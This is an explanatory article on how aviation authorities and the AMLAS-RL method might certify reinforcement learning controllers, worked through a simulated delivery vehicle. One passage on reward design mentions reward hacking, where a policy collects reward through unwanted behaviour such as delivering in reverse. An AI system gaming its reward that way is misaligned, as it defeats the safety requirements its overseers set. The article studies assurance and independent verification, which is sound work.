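# Certifiable reinforcement learning: proposals for constraining and documenting the training process

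## Why reinforcement learning strains established certification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers use it for control problems whose solutions they cannot easily write down, such as driving in traffic or managing a home's energy use.

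*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Authorities developed their methods for certifying software when people still wrote all of it. Those methods fit learned programs badly and programs trained by reinforcement learning even worse, so much of the certification literature leaves reinforcement learning out of scope.

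### The training loop

The example here is a small simulated delivery vehicle from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025). The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out and must not hit an obstacle on the way. It should also spend little time in eight zones that could damage its cargo.

At each time step the agent receives range readings in 16 directions around the vehicle for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, 48 in total. These readings are its view of the *state*. It then chooses an *action*, which sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. The simulator moves the vehicle, computes the new readings and gives the agent a *reward*. An *episode* is one run of this loop, from a random layout until the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or 500 time steps have passed.

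The reward function is short:

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$ and $\beta$ is a constant, so the vehicle earns reward for getting closer. The cost $c_t$ is 0.1 for a step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. (The paper prints both costs as negative numbers, which after the minus sign would pay the vehicle for crashing. That is presumably a slip on the page and not in the code, since the vehicle did learn to avoid the obstacle most of the time.)

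The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest *expected discounted return*, which from a starting state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation is there because chance enters into what happens next, and often into the choice of action as well. Discounting is convenient for the mathematics and slightly odd for safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision on the hundredth step weighs about 3.7 at the start of the episode, not 10.

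The vehicle's policy is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its numerical weights. A second network estimates the return from each action, and training adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions with higher estimates. No one tells the agent which wheel speeds were correct. When the engineers are satisfied, they stop training and fix the weights, producing a *frozen policy*.

### How conventional software earns approval

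The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the European Union, and its *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. First, the applicant presents the design, and the safety and environmental requirements in force on the application date become the basis for judging it. Second, the applicant proposes how to show compliance with each requirement, and EASA has to accept the proposal. Third, in the longest phase, the applicant demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests, while EASA's experts review documents and witness tests in as much detail as the risk warrants. Fourth, if the experts are satisfied, EASA issues the certificate. EASA therefore mostly judges evidence that the applicant has produced, so the form of that evidence matters a great deal.

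The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies to the software's level. An applicant with a learned controller may propose another means, but must persuade the authority to accept it.

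Safety engineers set the software's level through a hazard analysis. They list what each function does, work out what would happen if it failed, and grade the software by the worst outcome. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the scale. A failure that could be catastrophic calls for Level A and should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, while a hazardous one calls for Level B and a limit of once in ten million. In the paper's illustrative analysis, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, but failing to detect a runway is only "major" and leads to Level C. DO-178C sets more objectives for higher levels, with 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who produced an item must check it.

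Most of this rigour depends on traceability. Suppose an engineer were to write the delivery vehicle's controller by hand, starting from the requirement that the vehicle must stop when an obstacle is closer than 0.3 metres. A more detailed requirement then says that the controller must set both wheel speeds to zero if the smallest of the 16 obstacle readings is below 0.3. A few lines of code implement this, a test places an obstacle at 0.29 metres, and a file stores the result. The engineer records the links between all of these in both directions. An assessor can then trace the requirements to the code to check that every requirement is covered, and trace the code back to the requirements to check that every line has a reason to be there, which rules out functions that nobody asked for. *Verification* means checking an implementation against its requirements in this way.

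### Where the chain breaks

Neural networks, however they are trained, break the link between requirements and code that established certification relies on. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why. The code that runs a network is a simple sequence of arithmetic operations, and the network's behavior depends on weights set by a training algorithm. In practice, people cannot match individual weights to individual functions. Code coverage tests, which should reveal code that no requirement accounts for, also lose their meaning, because one randomly chosen input can execute all of the code. The paper avoids these problems by staying at Level D, where the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply, but this limits its approach to functions whose failure does little harm.

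Some writers attribute the difficulty to a lack of determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability assumes a system that gives the same output for the same input, and that a trained network does not meet this assumption. This seems to confuse whether a network is repeatable with whether it does what the engineers wanted. A frozen network that always outputs its highest-ranked action is as repeatable as any other program. But the relation between what the engineers wanted and what training produced is statistical, and repeating a test does not make the two match more closely.

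Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have already labelled with the right answer, at least offers a substitute for the missing link. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, use the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look, so developers collect millions of images and use them to complete the specification. They then have to show that the images represent the *operational design domain*, the declared conditions in which the detector is meant to work. Durand and colleagues would have the applicant list these conditions exhaustively (weather, time of day, type of runway) and state how often each should occur. This is laborious, but it gives auditors a dataset to inspect. They can recheck labels and count the night landings, and a separate team can hold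 back a test set that the developers never see.

Reinforcement learning takes that object away. In its place are a reward function and a simulator, and neither does the same job.

A reviewer can read a reward function and catch a wrong sign, but the function may not contain the system's safety requirements. Imrie and colleagues require their vehicle to reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most one mission in ten. The reward function includes none of these limits and has no term for energy. The twenty-first step in an unsafe zone incurs the same 0.1 penalty as the first, and a hundred such steps incur the same total penalty as one collision. Without discounting, the progress terms over an episode add up to $\beta(D_0 - D_T)$, so a slow trip to the goal receives the same reward as a quick one.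 Only the discount factor favours speed, and nobody derived it from the 250 time steps of energy that the vehicle carries. The designers choose rewards and penalties that they hope will produce a policy within the limits, and find out afterwards whether they did. A constrained Markov decision process brings the limits back into the formula by capping expected cost. The mismatch between reward and requirements is greatest in reward hacking, where the policy collects reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a vehicle that makes all its deliveries in reverse.

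Reinforcement learning also lacks a fixed dataset, as Tambon and colleagues point out, because interaction with the environment keeps generating new data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, calls this "active acquisition", meaning that the decisions the system takes while learning determine what it learns from. If a vehicle finds out early that obstacles bring large penalties and keeps well clear of them, it will gather little more experience of being close to one. A developer can log every step, but the log is a product of training rather than an input approved beforehand, and changing the reward or the random seed would produce a different log.

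In service, as in training, the policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. The images that reach a runway detector depend on the aircraft's location and the weather, and the operational design domain can cover both. The wheel speeds that the delivery vehicle's policy chooses determine which readings it gets a moment later. A list of permitted layouts specifies where an episode may start, but not which situations the policy will steer the vehicle into.

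Errors are also harder to define in reinforcement learning. An assessor can score a runway detector one image at a time, but Imrie and colleagues note that safe behaviour is hard to define for a single state-action pair, and that the analysis should cover sequences of steps. A vehicle that has spent 21 steps in unsafe zones has broken the 20-step limit, yet no single step was wrong. Driving straight at the obstacle from a metre away may also be fine if the policy turns in time, so the action cannot be labelled right or wrong without knowing what the policy does next.

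### Safe training, a safe policy, and a policy that keeps learning

"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to different things, and a certificate may concern only one of them.

Safety during training concerns harm the agent does while it is still learning. It matters when a physical machine explores, and the risk of accidents is a main reason developers train in simulators, where a collision only uses up some computing time. The delivery vehicle needs these collisions because it learns what an obstacle is from the penalty.

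Safety of the frozen policy means that the product behaves safely in service, once its weights no longer change. The accident record from training is not enough to establish this, because a policy that crashed thousands of times in a simulator can be safe in service, while one that trained without an accident can mishandle a situation that was absent from its training.

If a model continues learning after approval, its weights keep changing in operation. Durand and colleagues rule this out because the aircraft would then be running an unverified model. The evidence the authority accepted would apply to an earlier set of weights.

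The literature does not always distinguish reinforcement learning from learning in operation. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude systems that adapt in operation and give reinforcement learning as their example, although a developer can freeze a policy before delivery. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues is inconsistent about where such a policy belongs. It first describes offline learning as learning that ends before the system enters service, which includes an agent trained in a simulator and then frozen, but elsewhere describes it as learning from a frozen training set, which excludes that agent. Both papers, like those by Vidot and colleagues and Durand and colleagues, cover only supervised learning with fixed weights. That is a sensible first step, but it means that much of aviation's work on certifying learned software applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. Even the first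 aviation standard dedicated to learned software was still in development in 2026, with a target of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

Without a line-by-line trace, a developer needs another way to explain why a product is acceptable. Many of the proposals use a *safety case*, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The definition does not specify where the evidence should come from. Delseny and colleagues distinguish process-based certification, where assurance comes from following a prescribed development process, from property-based certification, where the applicant shows that the product itself has certain properties. They say an authority could combine the two.

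Under the process-based view, developers of reinforcement learning systems should design training so that the authority can scrutinize it. They should document and justify their decisions, derive training requirements from hazards, and build safety limits into the learning objective or the actions the agent may take. Under the rival view, the authority should examine the frozen policy and give little weight to how it was trained. The choice between them depends on whether an agent that complies in training will also comply in operation, and on whether a record of training can explain what the agent learned.

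## What certification authorities ask to see about training

EASA wants applicants to test the finished model, and also to plan the training, justify the choices behind it and keep records. The fullest account of these expectations is Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance rather than law. It covers supervised learning and, in less detail, unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for structure in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue, which it proposed in June 2026. An applicant who relies on Issue 02 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning therefore has to interpret much of it by analogy.

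### Learning assurance

For conventional software, authorities rely on development assurance, the requirements-based approach behind DO-178C. EASA keeps this approach for the system as a whole but accepts that it does not suit the parts that learn. For those parts it proposes *learning assurance*, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise (work on inputs it did not see in training) and be robust (keep working in adverse conditions).

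The definition depends on recognising errors in the learning process. In supervised learning, a wrong label is an error, and a second person can check the label. If the delivery vehicle's designers set the collision penalty at 10 and the vehicle still crashes too often, 10 was perhaps too low, but there is no correct value to compare it with.

Issue 02 is mostly numbered objectives. Many come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting an objective that EASA expects to accept. Two gradings determine which applications can use them.

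EASA restricts learned components partly by assurance level. For supervised learning, it will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain nothing at Level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only Level D. The runway detector that Durand and colleagues placed at Level C could therefore qualify, but a learned function that could produce a catastrophically wrong pitch angle could not. Engineers can normally justify a lower level for one component by backing it up with an independent one. EASA rules this out for items inside a learned component until it has more experience with them.

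The other grading is by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1 a person decides and acts with the machine's support. At Level 2 the machine may choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the machine has full authority, under remote monitoring (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. This limit matters for reinforcement learning, whose main appeal is in control tasks, where the agent itself acts. The delivery vehicle, driving alone, would be at Level 3B, so Issue 02 excludes it for its level of authority as well as for how it learned.

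### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw software development as a V, with the left arm going down from requirements to code and the right arm going back up through tests. EASA joins two Vs into a W. The first goes from requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second goes from that model to verified software on the aircraft's hardware. Developers may go back and forth between stages many times.

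The applicant writes down what the learned component must do, including its safety and security requirements, and defines the parameters and ranges of its operational design domain. The applicant then sets requirements for the accuracy, origin and labelling of the data, and for how independent the test data must be from the training data.

Training also produces requirements that nobody can trace to a higher level. Engineers who use DO-178C call these *derived requirements*, and EASA extends the idea to choices such as the model's architecture and learning algorithm. The applicant has to pass them to the team that assesses system safety and show that someone has worked out their effects. This is probably the most useful part of Issue 02 for reinforcement learning, because in many projects only the person who sets a reward value ever considers it. A collision penalty of 10, for example, does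 not follow from any higher-level requirement, so it would count as a derived requirement and safety engineers would have to review it.

**Data management.** The applicant collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model, and they hold back the test set for the final check. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data point with the other two and should ideally come from the real world. EASA allows an exception for surrogate models, which are trained to replace a slower calculation. Their test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This exception is a weak precedent for an agent trained in a simulator, because the simulator represents a physical world in which the agent will later act.

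The applicant must also show that the data cover the operational design domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each operating parameter into intervals, forming a grid of boxes, and count the data points in each box. Three parameters with ten intervals each give 1,000 boxes. The delivery vehicle's layouts involve 11 objects (the vehicle, the goal, eight zones and the obstacle), which makes 22 coordinates and, at ten intervals each, $10^{22}$ boxes. No simulator will fill that many, and even a full grid would cover only the layouts in which episodes start.

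**Learning process management.** Before formal training begins, the applicant chooses the model type and learning algorithm, sets the performance that training should reach, and records these decisions in the planning documents.

The developers run the training algorithm and measure the result on the validation set. If the result falls short, they change the settings, or even the type of model, and train again. EASA sets no limit on the number of attempts.

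During **learning process verification**, the developers evaluate the trained model on the test set. If the model fails and they go back to improve it, they may have to collect a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. For reinforcement learning, this is easy when the test consists of new random layouts, but much harder when it includes runs with a real vehicle.

During implementation, engineers convert the trained model into an *inference model*, the version that runs on the target hardware. They remove the parts used only for training, turn the weights into constants and write the software under existing standards. If they compress the model in a way that changes its behaviour, they must return to the learning stages and assess the effect. They then check that the inference model keeps the trained model's properties, within stated tolerances.

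This half of the W carries over to reinforcement learning better than the first half, since a frozen policy is a neural network like any other, but the tolerances need more care. A rounding difference in a runway detector affects one image, while in the delivery vehicle it slightly shifts the wheel speeds, which changes the next readings, and after 500 steps the two versions may be in quite different places. Comparing single outputs would miss this, so the applicant would want to compare whole episodes.

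**Verification of verification.** Finally, the applicant checks whether the test procedures were correct, whether they cover every requirement, and whether the datasets matched the declared domain. For the model's performance, EASA expects tests that cover all *pairs* of domain parameters. This is manageable for the vehicle, whose 22 coordinates form 231 pairs, or 23,100 combinations if each coordinate is divided into ten intervals. But whether the obstacle stands between the vehicle and the goal depends on six coordinates at once, so a test suite can cover every pair without including that situation.

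### What goes into the training record

Most of the documentation on training itself comes from the learning stages. EASA divides it among 16 objectives, LM-01 to LM-16, and another on configuration management, which means tracking versions and changes.

| Stage | What the applicant documents |
|---|---|
| Before training | Model architecture and the reasons for choosing the model; learning algorithm; loss function and its link to the performance metrics; initial weights and other settings; training hardware and software; acceptable levels of robustness and stability; expected performance on each dataset |
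| Training | Curves of the loss and the error during training; performance on the validation set; evidence that the process is reproducible; effects of any later compression |
| After training | Performance on the test set; tests against each requirement; sensitivity to changes in the training data or random starting weights; behaviour under sensor noise, at the edges of the domain and in adverse conditions; a description of the final model |
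| Throughout | Versions of the data, datasets and tools; changes and problem reports; archives from which others can retrieve and reproduce the work |

A *loss function* measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers, and training tries to minimise it. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the reward function, so the requirement to link the loss function to the performance metrics is promising. The delivery vehicle's designers would have to explain how 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone relates to a limit of 20 steps. They could not derive one from the other, but they would at least have to write down why they expected the chosen value to work.

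Other entries are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In Issue 02, "training environment" means the hardware and software on which training runs, whereas in reinforcement learning the *environment* is the simulated world in which the agent acts. The applicant must qualify the training environment according to how much the argument relies on it. A simulator is also software, so this objective arguably covers it, but checking that a simulator computes correctly does not show that its friction model resembles a warehouse floor.

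Reproducibility is also harder, because a new random seed changes an agent's experiences as well as its starting weights. An applicant could make a run repeatable by fixing every seed, but this would only show that repeating the run gives the same policy. EASA also expects an analysis of how sensitive the learning algorithm is to such changes, which is more informative. If ten seeds give ten policies with similar collision rates, that is some evidence that the training method is reliable. If only one of the ten policies is good and the developers shipped it, the assessor should know about the other nine.

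The assessor may not find out about abandoned training attempts. Under these objectives, the applicant should record the result of training and archive the datasets behind the frozen model, but EASA does not explicitly ask for a record of abandoned attempts. Change control would catch some of them, depending on when the applicant starts applying it. In a reinforcement learning project, the abandoned reward functions may be the most informative part of the history, since each was dropped because the designers saw behaviour they did not want.

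### How far test results stretch

Besides records, EASA wants a number. The applicant should provide a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in development. Let $E_{in}$ be the error rate on the training data and $E_{out}$ the expected error rate in operation. The gap between them is $G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$, and a bound takes the form

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

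so that the gap stays below the tolerance $\varepsilon$ except with a small probability $\delta$. One classical result, which EASA reproduces, gives

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of models is. For neural networks $d$ is typically at least as large as the number of weights. Take a modest network with $d$ of one million, ten million training images and $\delta = 0.01$. The formula then allows a gap of about 0.55, or 55 percentage points, which is useless. Bringing it down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data.

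In the meantime it points to bounds that are calculated from test results and don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence from roughly 26,500 independent test cases, however large the network is. With a simulator, the vehicle's developers could run 26,500 fresh missions overnight, and if the vehicle hit the obstacle in 8% of them, they could claim with some confidence that the true rate is below the limit of one in ten. The claim would hold only for missions drawn from that simulator and for a policy that nobody had tuned on those missions, so it would not cover a warehouse with a more slippery floor than the simulated one.

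### Models that arrive already trained

Issue 02 also covers applicants who buy a trained model, which is the closest EASA comes to addressing whether a finished product can be accepted without its training history. These applicants do not have to set requirements for a training process that is already over, and they can take credit from the supplier's documentation for most of the other training objectives. If that documentation is inadequate, the objectives apply to the applicant, who would probably have to repeat the training to show that it was reproducible. A buyer with no training record would still have to explain the gap, even with excellent test results.

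EASA (2026) has since put the principle more directly, writing in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This commits the agency to looking at training but leaves open how much a good training record could make up for weak tests. EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Those about training cover how the applicant selected, labelled and protected its datasets, and whether the datasets are representative. An authority assessing a reinforcement learning system would have to add its own questions about rewards and simulators.

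Under Issue 02, EASA will not accept applications for systems capable of online learning, in which the model keeps learning in service. The applicant must confirm that the system has no such capability.

### From guidance to rules

The Concept Paper is not binding in general, but EASA may bring its material into a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the agency will handle an issue the existing rules do not cover well. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* similarly proposes a special condition for learned systems, because the regulator considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for them.

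EASA is turning its guidance into general rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and adaptations of the rules for individual parts of aviation. The agency expects to amend 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, from initial airworthiness to drones and air traffic control. It names Issue 02 as the basis for the work, so the gaps in Issue 02 carry over.

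On 10 November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. According to the announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual domains. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

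Reinforcement learning appeared first in EASA's guidance rather than its rulemaking. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue addresses reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and explores Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA foresees no further Concept Papers under its current roadmap. Its list of recent work for the September conference still described Issue 03 as "proposed" and included no second rulemaking proposal.

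Even a final Issue 03 would only be guidance. EASA would have to go through rulemaking to turn it into rules on reinforcement learning, and it has started that process only for supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA slides hosted by ICAO, the United Nations body for civil aviation, show this consolidation phase running until 2027.

In parallel, a joint group of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, is preparing an industry standard numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA relies on it to supply details that Issue 02 leaves open, including how to demonstrate data quality. The standard was still in development in 2026, with a target date of December, so an applicant cannot yet cite it as settled practice.

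In the United States, the FAA is still developing guidance, as is EASA in Europe, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance usefully distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training is over, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. A frozen policy counts as learned, whatever method produced it.

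### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is already in force, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers of these systems must prepare, including the key design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods, the origin and labelling of the data, and signed and dated test reports. Providers must also state what the system is designed to optimise for, which for a reinforcement learning agent is the reward function. Annex IV therefore fits reinforcement learning better than its references to labelled datasets suggest.

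An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

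The AI Act's requirements reach aircraft through aviation rules rather than directly, because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA responded to the section of the Act containing those requirements with NPA 2025-07, part of its rulemaking task RMT.0742. An aircraft manufacturer therefore has more reason to follow that task than Annex IV, the Act's list of required technical documentation.

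The postponement matters for other products because, as Legal 500 explains, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (separate rules cover systems for public authorities). A company that starts selling a lift with a frozen policy as a safety component in July 2028 would not initially need an Annex IV file for it. Retraining the policy with a different reward function would presumably count as a significant change. Using the same reward function with a new random seed is harder to classify, even though the resulting policy might behave just as differently.

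## Building the safety argument while the agent is trained

EASA's objectives specify which training records an applicant should keep. An engineer writing a safety case also has to state what each record is supposed to prove. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS-RL, a method for doing both while the agent is still in training. Their worked example is the delivery vehicle.

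The reasons for starting the safety case early are mostly practical. An engineer who waits until after training may find that one of the requirements cannot be tested, or that nobody recorded the necessary measurements, and may then have to train the agent again. Under AMLAS-RL, the team settles the requirements before it builds a model and writes part of the argument at every stage.

### From AMLAS to AMLAS-RL

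The method adapts AMLAS, the earlier guidance for supervised learning. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS as six stages of assurance work that run alongside model development, with feedback that can send the team back to an earlier stage.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template, called an argument pattern, with its own claims and evidence. For the delivery vehicle, the top claim might be that the controller meets its safety requirements in the declared environment. The team would support this with claims that the requirements cover the hazards, that training exposed the agent to the whole environment, and that independent tests found no violated requirements. A document must support each claim, so an assessor who doubts the top claim can trace it to the evidence. This restores some traceability,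 although the links connect claims to evidence instead of requirements to code.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Safety requirements allocated to the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated safety requirements | Safety requirements in a form the engineers can build to |
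| 3. Data management | Requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements and a report justifying them; training plan; internal test plan; verification plan |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements from stage 2; training plan; internal test plan | Trained model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Requirements from stage 2; verification plan; trained model | Verification results and log |
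| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its environment; trained model; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

In stage 1 the vehicle's engineers carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they ask how the system could depart from its intended behaviour and what would follow. They find that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones during a mission puts the cargo at substantial risk. Collisions matter because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts operators in danger, whereas they can recover one that has merely stopped. These findings and the required success rate give the vehicle's three limits: SR1 (reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions), SR2 (no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones) and SR3 (a collision in at most 10% of missions). The printed wording of SR3 is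 garbled, but the later checks make its meaning clear.

Stage 2 turns such requirements into specifications the engineers can build to. For an object detector, this means working out how many missed objects and false alarms the whole system can tolerate. The vehicle's agent has complete control, so requirements on the vehicle apply directly to the agent, and Imrie and colleagues leave all three unchanged. They note that SR2 and SR3 compete with reaching the goal, so the engineers can expect a trade-off when they write the reward function.

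Passing the requirements to the component unchanged seems too hasty. The agent receives only 48 range readings, so it has no information about how much energy is left or how many steps it has spent in unsafe zones. Given the same readings, its policy has to act the same way on the nineteenth step in a zone as on the first. Training can lower the average number of such steps, but the policy can't treat 20 as a limit. If the team had translated SR2 into a requirement on the component, someone would have had to add a step counter to the inputs or argue that the agent could do without one. The documentation is useful here because an assessor could raise this problem from it alone, before any training.

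### Three plans in place of three datasets

Stage 3 of AMLAS produces the datasets that developers use for learning and verification. An agent in a simulator generates its data during training, so AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with three plans. AMLAS-RL keeps the four properties that AMLAS requires of data, but applies them to the source of the agent's states, usually the simulator.

*Relevance* means that the data match the intended use. In supervised learning, developers might have to collect images with the same camera model that the product will use. In a simulator, the sensor inputs have to resemble those of the deployed system, so the vehicle's 48 simulated range sensors should have the same reach and noise as the real ones.

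*Accuracy* means that the data are correct. In a set of skin lesion images, three experts might have to agree on each label. A simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, which an engineer could check by sending the same wheel speeds to the real and simulated vehicles and comparing where they end up.

*Completeness* means that the training data or simulator covers the operating environment. A model for an outdoor security camera needs training images from both day and night, and a simulator must be able to produce every condition the agent will meet. If the warehouse has ramps and the simulator has only flat floors, more training in that simulator will not make up for the missing ramps.

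*Balance* is about how often each kind of case appears, and a good simulator does not guarantee it. Imrie and colleagues assign it to the training plan, which should encourage the agent to explore and to revisit states where appropriate. Their own plan places every object uniformly at random, which may not achieve balance. If the arena were four metres square, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle would cover about 1% of the floor, so the vehicle would start there in roughly five of 500 training episodes. The verification team later chose this ring for its hardest test.

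The reward function also affects balance because it influences where the agent goes, but the team doesn't write it until stage 4. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between stages 3 and 4 and leave it for future work. The gap is fairly serious, because a team could justify its data requirements in stage 3 and then undo that justification by choosing a different collision penalty.

The training plan covers the simulator, how episodes run and end, how the agent perceives states and carries out actions, and what the developers record. For the vehicle, the developers choose Safety-Gymnasium, a software library of simulated tasks with penalties for unsafe behavior. Episodes may last up to 500 steps, twice as many as the vehicle's energy supply allows, to give the agent more room to explore. For each episode, the developers record the total reward, whether and how fast the vehicle reached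 the goal, any collision, and the time spent in unsafe zones. They start with 500 episodes, a number based on experience, and use the records to decide whether to test the model, train it further or rebuild it.

Under the plan, the developers treat the reward as a poor guide to behaviour. They can infer from a rising reward curve that the agent is learning something, and from a flat one that learning may have converged, but they cannot tell from either how often the vehicle crashes. They therefore log collisions and zone time separately.

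**The internal test plan** sets out how the developers will evaluate their own model. They will run 1,000 trials with random layouts and compare the averages with the requirements. Each trial ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy.

**The verification plan** comes from an independent team, whose task is to find out if and when the agent fails. The developers are not allowed to see the plan while they build the system. The team plans 500 random trials, 250 trials that start near the obstacle, and model checking, which computes the probability of events in a mathematical model of a system.

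Both teams can always test the agent on layouts it has never met, because a simulator can easily generate new ones. But the developers must not know which situations the verifiers consider dangerous, because they could then train for those situations and neglect the rest. This secrecy serves the same purpose as a held-back test set in supervised learning.

The second team also guards against lucky results. AMLAS-RL allows developers to build several candidate models, optionally with different reward functions, and submit the one that does best in internal tests. If they built ten policies that all had a true success rate of 58%, below the limit in SR1, and ran 1,000 trials of each, there would be a better than even chance that at least one would score 60.2% or more. New trials by a second team would tend to give that policy a lower score, and the assessor would know to expect this if the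 development log listed all ten candidates.

### The vehicle in training and in tests

In stage 4 the developers choose deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm suited to tasks where readings and actions vary continuously. They record this choice and its justification in the development log. In DDPG, the policy network is called the *actor*, and the second network, which estimates returns, is called the *critic*.

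Imrie and colleagues insist that the log also include the reward function and any cost function. If the agent turns out to have exploited the reward, the cause may be a safety requirement that was too vague to guide whoever wrote the function. The team can use the log to work out which stage to go back to.

The trained vehicle reached the goal with energy left in 60.2% of the 1,000 internal trials. It spent an average of 15.94 time units per mission in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in 7.56% of missions. The developers judged that it met all three requirements and passed it to the verification team.

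The paper could have examined the failures more closely. 60.2% of missions succeeded and 7.56% ended in a collision, so the remaining 32% or so must have run out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so they took about 89 steps. A vehicle still on its way after 250 steps has probably got stuck or gone round in circles. These failures don't violate SR1, since a stranded vehicle endangers nobody, but an engineer would want to know the cause before trusting the policy.

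In stage 5 the verifiers ran their own trials. For the model checking they built a *discrete-time Markov chain*, a model in which the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each state recorded the vehicle's remaining energy, its distances to the obstacle and the zones, and whether it was travelling normally, inside an unsafe zone, crashed or at its goal. The team ran 5,000 more trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. They then wrote the safety requirements as formulas in a logic for probabilistic systems and computed the results with the program PRISM.

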